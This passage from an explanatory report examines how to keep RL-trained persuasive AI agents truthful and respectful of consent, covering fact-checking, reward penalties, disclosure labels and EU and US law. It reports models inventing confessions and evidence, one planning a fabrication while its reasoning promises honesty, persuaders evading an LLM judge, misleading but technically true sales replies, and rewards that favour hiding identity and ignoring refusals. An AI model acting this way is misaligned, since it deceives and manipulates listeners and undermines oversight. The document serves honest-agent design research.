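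Testing whether the empathy term reduces false claims would take more conversations than the 2022 tests used, such as the 40 dialogues that Mishra and colleagues evaluated. If 20% of conversations contained a false claim without the term and 10% with it, researchers would need about 200 conversations per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Samad, Mishra, Kirti and their colleagues did not run such a test. They measured qualities such as fluency, empathy and persuasiveness, and the two donation studies counted a higher share of replies with a persuasion strategy as an improvement, whether or not the replies were true. Wei and colleagues' courtroom would be an easy place to start, because it already has a fixed list of evidence and a prosecutor that learns to fabricate. Adding a politeness term to the prosecutor's reward would show whether it invents fewer confessions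 or just presents them more politely.

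## How can a persuasive agent be kept truthful?

Politeness and empathy scores don't measure truth, so a designer who wants an honest persuader has to address false claims directly. The designer can leave the model unchanged and check each reply before the listener sees it, or change what the model learns through its examples or reward.

### Looking up the facts

*Seamlessly Integrating Factual Information and Social Content with Persuasive Dialogue* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes an early donation chatbot with a separate component for factual questions. When a listener asks about the charity, this component finds the most similar question in the PersuasionForGood dataset and returns the answer a human persuader gave. Another model then adds the next appeal from a fixed agenda.

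The answers are consistent, but nobody checked them, so if a crowd worker guessed, the chatbot repeats the guess. The agenda also includes steps that a program can't carry out honestly, such as telling the listener that it will donate $2 itself.

A class of 108 students tried either this chatbot or a simpler one that only followed the agenda. They rated the new one significantly more competent. Its average dishonesty rating was 1.91 out of 5, compared with 2.14 for the simpler one, but this difference was not significant, and students could only rate the dishonesty they noticed.

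Furumai, Legaspi and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval*, checked claims against documents. Their system, PersuaBot, writes each reply in five steps:

1. A language model drafts a reply.
2. The system splits the draft by purpose, such as telling a story about the charity's impact.
3. It checks each factual claim against pages from the charity's website.
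4. If the pages don't support a claim, it searches them for a fact that serves the same purpose, and drops the passage if it finds none.
5. It rewrites the whole reply around the facts it has found.

In their example, the draft describes Maria, an invented girl who had to leave school because of poverty. The Marias in Hong and colleagues' donation conversations were probably invented too. The search finds Maha and Maya, two sisters injured by a landmine in Yemen while collecting firewood. The final reply tells their story instead, so the appeal is still emotional but now has a source.

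Furumai and colleagues had 160 crowd workers play potential donors, 40 for each of four chatbots. One comparison system, by Semnani and colleagues, also retrieves facts, but it removes unsupported claims without looking for replacements that serve the same purpose.

| Chatbot | Claims that the sources supported | Persuasiveness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| PersuaBot | 94.3% | 3.9 |
| Semnani and colleagues' system | 88.8% | 3.1 |
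| The 2022 donation chatbot | 79.9% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 without checks | 76.1% | 3.5 |

Replacing false claims did not make the chatbot less persuasive. People rated it as more persuasive than both unchecked GPT-3.5 and a system that removes claims without replacing them. With so few participants, the difference from GPT-3.5 could be chance, but the difference from the other system probably isn't. The participants were playing a role, and nobody gave money.

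Removing claims can make a chatbot less accurate. When Llama 3 tried to interest sceptical simulated travellers in Japan, the sources supported 80.5% of its claims without any checks, but only 66.8% with Semnani and colleagues' system, which removes claims. Furumai and colleagues explain that a model left with too few facts to be persuasive makes unfounded claims instead.

PersuaBot takes its facts from the charity's own website, and a charity has little reason to publish criticism of itself. When one participant asked how donors could know that the charity didn't misuse their money, the chatbot replied that 85% of the charity's spending went to programmes. The answer is relevant and has a source, but a sceptical donor might want independent evidence.

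None of these chatbots was trained on an outcome reward. If a designer combines such a reward with fact-checking, the timing of the check matters. A check during training stops most invented claims from reaching the listener, so those claims earn no reward. If the designer adds the check only after training, the model may already have learned to invent facts in every conversation, and the check has to catch them all.

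### Instructions and clean examples

Wei and colleagues tried several ways to stop their courtroom prosecutor agents from learning to manipulate. The simplest was a longer prompt that defined all 42 tactics and forbade the 11 misaligned ones.

They also gave some prosecutors clean examples to imitate before RL. To make these, they set aside 200 trials, had a model argue them, and kept 614 games in which the LLM judge found no misaligned tactics. That model was the prosecutor's own original model in one version and the stronger GPT-5.4-mini in the other. The table shows how much each step reduced the number of different misaligned tactics per game before any RL.

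| Remedy | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Longer prompt | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Longer prompt and the model's own clean examples | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Longer prompt and GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples | −45.1% | −16.4% |

The models quickly went back to the forbidden tactics once RL rewarded belief change. However, those that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini still used fewer of them than untreated models after the same amount of training.

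In one game, Qwen3-4B lists the forbidden tactics in its private reasoning and promises "no false claims or misrepresentation". In the same reasoning, it plans to present a threatening letter that isn't in the evidence, and labels this "evidence-based persuasion", one of the allowed tactics. As the prosecutor, it then tells the juror that the letter dates from 1 November 1849, a week before the assault, but the assault took place two days later, on 3 November.

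### Penalising manipulative tactics

The next remedy changes the reward itself:

reward = belief shift + formatting bonus − 0.3 × number of misaligned tactics

An LLM judge identifies which of the 11 tactics the prosecutor used in each game. A prosecutor that both invents evidence and dictates the verdict loses 0.6 in reward. Wei and colleagues trained with this reward for 200 steps, keeping the longer prompt. The changes below are apparently relative to the models before RL.

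| Starting point | Model | Misaligned tactics | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clean examples | Qwen3-4B | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| No clean examples | Qwen3-8B | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini's examples | Qwen3-4B | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini's examples | Qwen3-8B | −60.5% | +48.5% |

The prosecutors became more persuasive and less manipulative than they were at the start. But training on belief change alone had raised the belief shift by about 75% for the smaller model and 130% for the larger one, so the penalty removed much of that gain. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models without clean examples did not explore enough to find effective honest tactics. GPT-5.4-mini's examples gave models a better start, while a model's own examples made little difference by the end.

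In the case of the stolen sailor's clothes, the prosecutor trained on belief change alone invented a written confession and a surveillance video. In one game, the prosecutor trained with the penalty and GPT-5.4-mini's examples instead relied on the constable's discovery of the clothes and the defendants' false denials. The juror's belief in the defendants' guilt rose from 10% to 35% and then to 82%, and the juror chose to convict after the second round.

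Coercive tactics fell more than distortive ones, perhaps because giving them up weakened the arguments less. Telling a juror that guilt is 90% likely probably adds little once the juror has seen the evidence, whereas an invented confession supplies proof that the case lacks. The judge can also spot coercion from the argument alone, but has to compare the argument with the evidence to spot a false claim.

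The penalty may also have let fabrication persist because it applies once per kind of tactic. A prosecutor loses 0.3 whether it invents one fact or six, so after the first invention the penalty doesn't discourage more. The reported reductions also count kinds of tactic, so they wouldn't show a drop from six invented facts to two. Penalizing each false claim would fix the penalty, though the judge's mistakes would then matter more.

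### How large must the penalty be?

The four charity conversations used earlier to explain GRPO show how to set a penalty. The three honest ones raised the donor's belief by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, and the one with the invented ranking raised it by 0.6. If the judge detects the invention and deducts 0.3, that conversation's reward is 0.3, the same as the two better honest ones. GRPO gives all three an advantage of +0.58, so training still makes the invented ranking more likely. A penalty of 0.5 lowers the dishonest conversation's reward to 0.1 and its advantage to −1.51.

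This assumes a judge that never misses. If it catches 80% of inventions, a penalty of 0.3 costs the liar 0.24 on average. The dishonest conversation is then worth 0.36, and lying pays again. For lying to be a losing strategy on average, the designer needs:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from lying

The gain here is 0.3, the difference between the dishonest conversation and the better honest ones.

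| Share of inventions caught | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.375 |
| 50% | 0.60 |
| 25% | 1.20 |

False alarms raise the minimum penalty, because the judge then penalizes some honest conversations too. If the judge catches 80% of lies but also flags 10% of honest conversations, lying raises the chance of a penalty by only 70 percentage points. The penalty must then exceed 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43.

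A very large penalty can't make up for a poor judge under GRPO. Because the method divides by the standard deviation, the lowest advantage that one conversation in a group of four can receive is −1.73, however large the deduction. Suppose the penalty is 1 and the judge catches 40% of inventions. The dishonest conversation earns 0.2 on average, less than the better honest ones, so the rule above says that lying doesn't pay. But its advantage is +1.67 when the judge misses the lie and −1.71 when the judge catches it:

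0.6 × 1.67 − 0.4 × 1.71 = about +0.3

Training therefore still reinforces the lie. If the other three conversations are honest, as they are here, no penalty is large enough to prevent this when the judge misses more than about half of the made-up claims.

The gain from lying also depends on the listener. An agent gains little by lying to a donor who is already convinced, but it may gain a lot by lying to one who demands specific proof, so a penalty that deters lying to the first donor can be too small for the second. In the courtroom, training on belief change alone raised the smaller model's belief shift by 0.37 and the larger one's by 0.49. Both gains exceed 0.3, though fabrication was only one source of them.

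### Teaching a model to recognise its own inventions

Wei and colleagues tested whether models invent facts only because they lose track of the evidence, which would make a penalty less necessary. They trained prosecutor models to label statements as true or false while also learning to persuade. The models became almost perfect at identifying invented claims, but used about as many misaligned tactics as models without this training. The penalty reduced these tactics without making the models much better at identifying invented claims.

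One explanation is that the reward for belief change was still there. A model that recognises an invented confession as false still earns more by presenting it. But the models may also have learned less than their scores suggest, because of how the researchers built the training examples:

| Kind of statement | Correct label | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that a prosecutor had invented | False | About 10 words |
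| Real item of evidence | True | About 33 words |
| Real item with one detail changed | False | About 35 words |
| Real item in different words | True | About 35 words |

The last two kinds were meant to stop the models from relying on length or style. They do this for long statements, but almost every short statement in the training data was still false. The test used short claims that prosecutors had invented, so a model could have scored well by labelling short statements as false. The experiment shows that training a model to pass this test doesn't make it honest, but it is weaker evidence that actually recognising false statements wouldn't help.

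### Rewarding accurate beliefs

In their house-showing task, Abdulhai and colleagues used belief misalignment as a training signal, so the seller scored better when the buyer's beliefs moved closer to the truth. They first trained a Llama model with about eight billion parameters to imitate existing dialogues, then applied reinforcement learning.

| Version of the seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
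|---|---|---|
| Llama's standard chat version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Imitation of filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| RL for task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| RL for task reward and accurate beliefs | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| RL for accurate beliefs only | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The last version used PPO, an older RL method that GRPO was developed from. The two versions above it used KTO, which learns from examples labelled as desirable or undesirable.

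The paper's headline figure is a 77.6% reduction in deception, from 0.49 for Llama's standard chat version to 0.11 after RL. Measured from the imitation model used just before RL, which scored 0.37, the reduction is about 70%. The 77.6% is not a fall in the number of lies. If the researchers' rescaling is linear, buyers who talked to the original chat model already finished closer to the truth than they began, and the RL-trained seller corrected about three times as many mistakes per message.

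Task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, although Abdulhai and colleagues describe this as no significant sacrifice. Honesty may not have caused the drop, since the seller trained only for task reward also scored 0.40. This RL setup seems to have hurt performance regardless of the reward. Compared with the standard chat version, imitating filtered dialogues cut misalignment by almost half and barely lowered task reward.

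The seller with the best honesty score was not rewarded for persuasion. The version rewarded for both honesty and persuasion scored lower, at 0.29, but it also used a different RL method, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference came from the persuasion reward. Prompting larger models to be truthful gave mixed results. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.75, while a Gemma model scored 0.33.

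Using belief misalignment as a reward can teach a persuader to correct a listener's mistakes, even though the measure can't detect a mistake that is left uncorrected. During training, an attempt that corrects the mistake scores better than one that doesn't, so RL makes the correction more likely. If the correction loses a donation, though, the designer has to weight accuracy heavily enough to outweigh the loss.

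The score is also divided by the number of messages, so a seller who corrects two mistakes in two messages scores twice as high as one who takes four. This encourages sellers to state the facts early, but it rewards ending the conversation before the buyer can ask about anything else.

### Can a persuader fool the judge?

All of these rewards depend on a language model to detect false claims or estimate beliefs. A persuader trained against such a judge could become honest or learn to manipulate in ways the judge misses, and either would lower the measured rate of manipulation. *TruthRL* (2025), which uses RL to make models answer questions more truthfully, concludes that a good verifier matters as much as the design of the reward.

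In the courtroom game, the same Qwen model served as the juror and as the judge that set the penalties and measured how well they worked. Wei and colleagues repeated their tests with a different juror but kept the same judge. Their human check is somewhat reassuring because it included games from models halfway through penalty training. Reviewers agreed with 91% of the judge's verdicts on the six most common tactics, though they had seen those verdicts first.

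The judge's instructions also say not to count statements about what is missing as fabrications, so a prosecutor could falsely say that a defendant has no alibi without raising the count. The judge might still flag this as misrepresentation if the evidence mentions an alibi, but a persuader that tries thousands of arguments has many chances to find wordings that the judge doesn't flag.

A designer can make it harder for the persuader to hide false claims by scoring the finished model with a judge that played no part in training, preferably one from another developer. If the training judge reports far fewer false claims than the new one, the persuader has probably learned to avoid detection by the training judge. People should also read some conversations before seeing any judge's verdict.

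### True statements that mislead

Fact-checking doesn't stop a persuader from leaving things out. In the two rounds of the clothes case that Wei and colleagues print, the penalty-trained prosecutor never mentions that one defendant's wife testified to carrying the bag into the front room herself. Her testimony fits the defence's claim of a misunderstanding. The game's rules allow the omission, so the prosecutor isn't penalised for it.

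Abdulhai and colleagues give an example from customer support. A shopper wants a light laptop with a touchscreen and a long battery life, and the agent recommends one that has none of these. When the shopper asks about the screen, the agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel". When the shopper asks whether that means a touchscreen, the agent talks about a "streamlined interface". The shopper ends up believing the laptop has all three features. The LLM judge flags no deceptive messages, but belief misalignment is 0.6.

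If a full list of the facts exists, a designer could compare the listener's belief with that of a second listener who has read the whole list. For example, if the complete evidence would make a juror 60% sure of guilt and the prosecutor's selection makes one 96% sure, the designer could penalize the prosecutor for the 36-point difference. This would discourage overselling by any method, including omission and emotional pressure. It would also limit how persuasive the agent could be, because an agent with a weak case would earn little. Wei and colleagues did not test such a reward, though their courtroom setup includes everything needed to do so.

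### When there is no list of facts

Most real persuasion has nothing like the Old Bailey evidence list. A shop can give its agent a product catalogue, and a charity can supply its accounts, but nobody can list every fact relevant to a political argument in advance, and a claim missing from the list may still be true. Furumai and colleagues allowed for this by giving their fact-checkers a third label, "not enough information", and rechecking those claims against the whole collection of documents.

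The list of facts can also be wrong. In one of Abdulhai and colleagues' nutrition examples, it includes the claim that giving up all carbohydrates boosts energy. The nutritionist tells the patient that this can cause a short-term loss of energy and that many people do better on a balanced diet. The researchers describe this reply as moderately deceptive because it moves the patient away from the listed claim. An agent trained on that score would learn to recommend cutting out all carbohydrates.

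Without a list, the judge has to look claims up, as Hackenburg and colleagues' search-enabled GPT-4o did. Its ratings were close enough to those of professional fact-checkers to be used for comparing groups of conversations. They are less reliable for penalizing a single reply, because the persuader learns from each error, whether the judge penalizes a true claim or misses a false one. Searching during training would also be slow, because a persuader produces many versions of each conversation.

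The other option is to write a list of checked facts first and allow the agent to use only those. This is practical for one charity, but Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments covered 707 political positions, and even 25 facts for each would come to about 17,700. Their newer GPT-4o could use about 25 in a single conversation. An agent that ran out would have to repeat itself, stop or start making up facts.

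## How can disclosure and consent be built in?

An agent that uses only checked facts can still hide that it is a program, or keep asking after the listener has said no. Zeng and colleagues emphasise transparency, autonomy and consent when they describe their donation agent, but its reward has no term for any of them. "Consent" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own rule or reward:

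| What the listener has | A possible rule | A possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that the persuader is a machine | The software shows a notice before the first message | Points if the listener can say afterwards what they were talking to |
| Knowledge that it aims to persuade | The notice also states the goal and who set it | Points if the listener can name the goal |
| The ability to refuse | The agent stops after a clear no | A cost for every extra minute of the listener's time |
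| A choice they still endorse later | The seller offers easy refunds | Payments count only if the listener stands by them after a delay |

Disclosure does not ensure free consent. A donor may know that a fundraising chatbot is a program whose goal is to get donations and still give only because it wouldn't stop asking.

### Why an outcome reward favours hiding

Rewarding an agent for donations or sales encourages it to hide anything that makes people less likely to pay. Suppose a sales agent sells to 10% of customers who take it for a person and to 2% of those who know it is a program. When a customer asks whether it is human, an evasive answer earns an average reward of 0.10 and an honest one earns 0.02. Over many attempts, RL will make the evasive answer more common, even if nobody told the agent to evade the question.

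The gap in this example is about as large as one measured in real sales calls. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a call from a chatbot or a human worker. A chatbot that didn't identify itself sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed what it was at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew were curt and judged the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

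Disclosing later reduced the loss, so a conversion reward would also favour delaying disclosure. The full headline of *Chatbots can help improve sales* (2020), an article from Temple University, where Luo worked, adds the condition "provided you don't reveal" that it's a chatbot.

A designer can have the surrounding software show the disclosure notice, so the agent can't control whether it appears. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) used this approach in an experiment on political persuasion. The survey page displayed the notices, and the chatbot had no information about which one each person saw. An agent trained with this setup can't learn to omit the notice, but it could still learn to write in ways that make people doubt it.

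In an early donation experiment, some people doubted a label that identified a chatbot as a bot. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, had a chatbot ask 790 people to give to Save the Children. The name beside each of its messages was either "Jessie" or "Jessie (bot)". Of the people who saw the "(bot)" label, 36.1% still thought they had talked to a human, about the same as the 34.3% of people who thought so without the label. Some explained that the replies seemed heartfelt.

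People who thought Jessie was human had about 1.55 times the odds of donating. They may just have been more trusting, but if seeming human does raise donations, a donation reward will reinforce human-sounding replies even if the agent is labeled as a program. A designer could counter this by extending belief misalignment, a measure that counts the listener's mistaken beliefs, to include "I am talking to a program" and "it wants me to donate" among the facts it checks. The agent would lose points if the listener ended up wrong about either.

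### Does an AI label still change the outcome?

Jessie's label had no clear effect on donations overall. Among people who believed the name they saw, Shi and colleagues found that the odds of donating were 0.59 times as high with the "(bot)" label as with plain "Jessie". But this comparison keeps only about a third of the people who saw no label and almost two thirds of those who saw one, so the two groups may have differed in more than the label.

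Newer experiments with text have found that disclosure has little or no effect on persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote every message, but some participants were told the author was an AI, some were told it was a human expert, and some were told nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label changed this by only 0.11 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.73 to +1.96).

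Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found the same in live conversations with 1,500 British adults, possibly because the label told people nothing new. In every version of the experiment, including those without a label, 98% to 99% of participants said they had talked to a chatbot.

An agent that argues about policy in text therefore seems to gain little by hiding that it is an AI. These experiments didn't involve sales or phone calls, so they don't show whether the large loss that Luo and colleagues measured has disappeared.

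### Revealing the aim

Revealing the chatbot's goal had a much larger effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used the most persuasive prompt from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, which told the model to argue with facts and evidence and not to reveal its goal. One group saw a card quoting these instructions, including the one to hide the goal.

| Notice | Rise in support for the policy |
|---|---|
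| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, with the goal and instructions | 6.3 |

After adjustment, the fuller notice cut persuasion by 6.8 points compared with no notice. That is almost three times the gain that Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model gave the Llama models, so a stance-change reward strongly favors agents that hide their aim.

People who read the chatbot's instructions silently argued back more, rated the conversation as more manipulative and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. They may have reacted partly to learning that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal. A charity that gave no such order would have a less damning notice to show, and showing it might do the charity less harm. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested disclosing the goal, the method and the concealment only together, not separately.

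Halving persuasion also doesn't necessarily improve people's judgement. The chatbot argued mainly with factual claims, and participants may have discounted the true ones as much as the false ones. The experiment also required at least two rounds of conversation, whereas someone outside it could leave as soon as they read the notice.

People's stated reactions to a disclosure can differ from its effect on them. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot secretly adapted to people's physiological signals, and the researchers revealed this halfway through the session. People then rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but there was no matching change in how their opinions shifted. Because everyone learned of the sensing at the same point, some of the drop in ratings could be due to the passage of time.

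### Preparing the listener

Listeners can also learn about persuasive AI beforehand, which doesn't depend on the seller's cooperation. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, 274 American adults either watched a video on the history of AI or used LLMimic, a tutorial in which users play a language model in training by predicting the next word, imitating example answers and picking the reply a reward model would prefer. The tutorial also shows how models use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

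Each participant then talked to one of three agents running on GPT-4o. One raised money for Save the Children, one asked for money without naming a cause, and one helped book a hotel while promoting certain hotels as "Featured". The 42% reduction in the odds of being persuaded would lower a 50% success rate to about 37%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from a 4% to a 65% reduction.

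Success rates fell in all three scenarios, so the tutorial made people harder to persuade even for a charity. Among those who paid, LLMimic users gave more to the charity ($71.81 compared with $62.45) and less to the unexplained request ($43.18 compared with $60.82). They may have become more discerning, but the comparison covers only people who agreed to pay, probably a few dozen or fewer in each group, and the tutorial may have changed who agreed. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts after the tutorial and the video, so a general distrust of AI doesn't explain the difference in persuasion.

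### Letting people refuse

The dialogue agent Jessie asked listeners who agreed to donate whether they would consider giving more, and went through its remaining appeals with those who didn't agree before closing the conversation. One participant decided Jessie was a chatbot because it "kept asking repeatedly".

Some training rewards encourage an agent to keep a reluctant person from clearly refusing. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, the agent loses three points for an outright refusal but only one if the listener remains undecided.

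Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025), in *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, trained a model that reads the transcript of a live sales call and decides whether the salesperson should continue or quit. The model never speaks to the customer. Its reward is the profit from any completed sale minus the value of the salesperson's time on the call.

The researchers trained the agent on recorded calls from a European telecommunications firm. Because waiting doesn't change what anyone says, they could calculate from a finished call what the agent would have earned by quitting at each point. The best decision was to wait if the call ended in a sale whose profit exceeded the cost of the time, and otherwise to quit at the first opportunity. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reproduce these decisions from the transcript up to each point.

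A version of the agent that could quit after 60 or 90 seconds kept 130 of 132 sales and cut total call time by 36% on calls not used in training. Manzoor and colleagues estimate that using the saved time for new calls would raise sales by 33%, or by 37% if the agent could also quit after 30 seconds. Both estimates are projections from past calls, since the firm's salespeople did not work with the agent.

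Human salespeople tended to wait until the customer said "no me interesa" ("I'm not interested"), which rarely happened early in a call. The stopping agent detected subtler signs of disinterest. A reward that accounts for the seller's time can therefore spare unwilling people a few minutes of pitching, even though it wasn't designed for their benefit.

This incentive almost disappears when a chatbot does the talking. Suppose a sale is worth $60 and the agent must decide whether to continue for three more minutes:

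| Cost of a minute | Cost of continuing | Continue if the chance of a sale exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $1 (human seller) | $3.00 | 5% |
| $0.01 (chatbot) | $0.03 | 0.05% |
| $0.01, plus $1 for the listener's time | $3.03 | about 5% |

A chatbot rewarded only for sales would keep talking to someone with a one in 1,000 chance of buying. Penalizing it for taking up the listener's time gives it an incentive to stop, but only when a sale is unlikely. It would still have an incentive to keep pressing an unwilling person who tends to give in under pressure. To protect that person, the designer needs a fixed rule that the chatbot must stop asking after a clear refusal, and a button that ends the conversation without going through the chatbot.

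### Will the listener still agree tomorrow?

Zeng and colleagues' change-of-mind penalty takes points away when a listener's decision changes, which seems to reward lasting agreement. An agent can reduce the penalty by not pressing unsure people for a promise, which avoids hollow commitments. But it can also do so by ending the chat as soon as someone says yes, or by telling a donor who has second thoughts that they already gave their word.

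Hiding that the agent is a machine may also make promises less reliable. In Shi and colleagues' data, people who thought Jessie was human had about twice the odds of giving a different amount than they had promised. The researchers suggest that people feel pressure to look generous in front of another person. If so, an agent rewarded for promises would earn more reward by seeming human, even when people didn't give the money they promised.

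A designer could instead wait for the refund period to end and count only the money that people chose not to take back. In this made-up example, three agents each ask 100 people for $10:

| Agent | Gifts | Refunds | Reward on the day | Reward after refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 35 | 2 | $350 | $330 |
| Pushy | 50 | 20 | $500 | $300 |
| Pushy, and obstructs refunds | 50 | 8 | $500 | $420 |

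When refunds are subtracted from the reward, the patient agent scores higher than the ordinary pushy one. However, an agent that can make refunds harder to get scores highest, so someone else has to handle refunds. Refunds are also a poor measure of small regrets, because few people will reclaim 30 cents.

Asking people later whether they would make the same choice would capture more of these regrets, particularly if they were also told facts that the agent had left out. Salvi and colleagues came close to this when they revealed which books were sponsored and let readers swap again. A designer could reward the agent only for choices that people keep after such a disclosure.

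The delay slows training, and other events in the listener's life add noise. The designer also has to distinguish regret from fading influence. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their fundraising chatbot had no effect on a second donation months later, but a person can decline to give again without regretting the first gift. No published experiment appears to have trained a persuader on delayed endorsement or on payments net of refunds.

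### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has required chatbots to identify themselves since 2 August 2026. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, providers must design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with one, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The notice must come no later than the first interaction, which rules out the late disclosure that protected sales in Luo and colleagues' experiment. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, with a lower maximum for small and medium-sized companies.

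The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets this duty, though they don't bind the courts. Calling the agent an "assistant" doesn't satisfy it. An agent that deals with people on someone's behalf should also disclose whom it acts for, and it should identify itself again when a person asks or seems confused. The exception for obvious cases applies only when there is almost no doubt that the agent is an AI, so a charity couldn't rely on it just because most British participants recognised an unlabelled chatbot. A company that retrains an existing system and puts it into service under its own name becomes a provider, and this would include a charity that trained a bought-in chatbot to increase donations.

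A disclosure label doesn't make manipulation legal. *Article 5* of the Act bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate clause covers exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, which is relevant to agents that push harder on customers who are short of money. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and require a case-by-case assessment.

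The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban on manipulation applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. A company that trains an agent with outcome rewards therefore can't defend itself simply by showing that the agent learned its tactics without instructions. But a false claim that wins a 30-cent donation would probably not cause enough harm for the ban to apply. For sales, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a lower threshold. It prohibits misleading claims and omissions that would affect an average consumer's decision, and it treats hiding a commercial purpose as a misleading omission.

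California's bot law, which took effect in July 2019, is narrower than the EU's duty. As passed, it prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that the bot is a bot is not liable under that law. The text does not mention charitable donations.

The US Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision, whether or not the company meant to deceive them. A company can therefore break the law if its agent invents a product feature, even if training produced that behavior by accident. The Act generally doesn't cover genuine charities, but it does cover the for-profit fundraisers they hire.

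The Telemarketing Sales Rule also requires the phone callers it covers to say promptly whom they represent and that they are calling to sell something or ask for a donation. They must stop calling anyone who has asked that seller or charity not to call again.

| Law | Sales agent | Donation agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Must identify itself as AI unless this is obvious | Same |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Must not manipulate people in ways likely to cause significant harm | Same |
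| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Must not mislead consumers or hide that it is selling | Usually doesn't apply to a simple request for a gift |
| California's bot law, as passed | Must not pose as human to deceive buyers | Doesn't mention donations |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Must not make deceptive claims | Applies to hired fundraisers, but generally not to charities |
| US Telemarketing Sales Rule | Must state the purpose of a call and honour requests not to call | Same for hired fundraisers |

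None of these rules expressly requires a charity's website chatbot to show donors its instructions, although this kind of notice halved persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisers to identify political advertisements and name their sponsors. They would also make the stated purpose binding and open to audit, because a company could otherwise misstate it. For an agent trained with donations as its reward, an accurate notice would have to describe that reward as well as the prompt, since the prompt might contain only an instruction to have a friendly chat about the charity.
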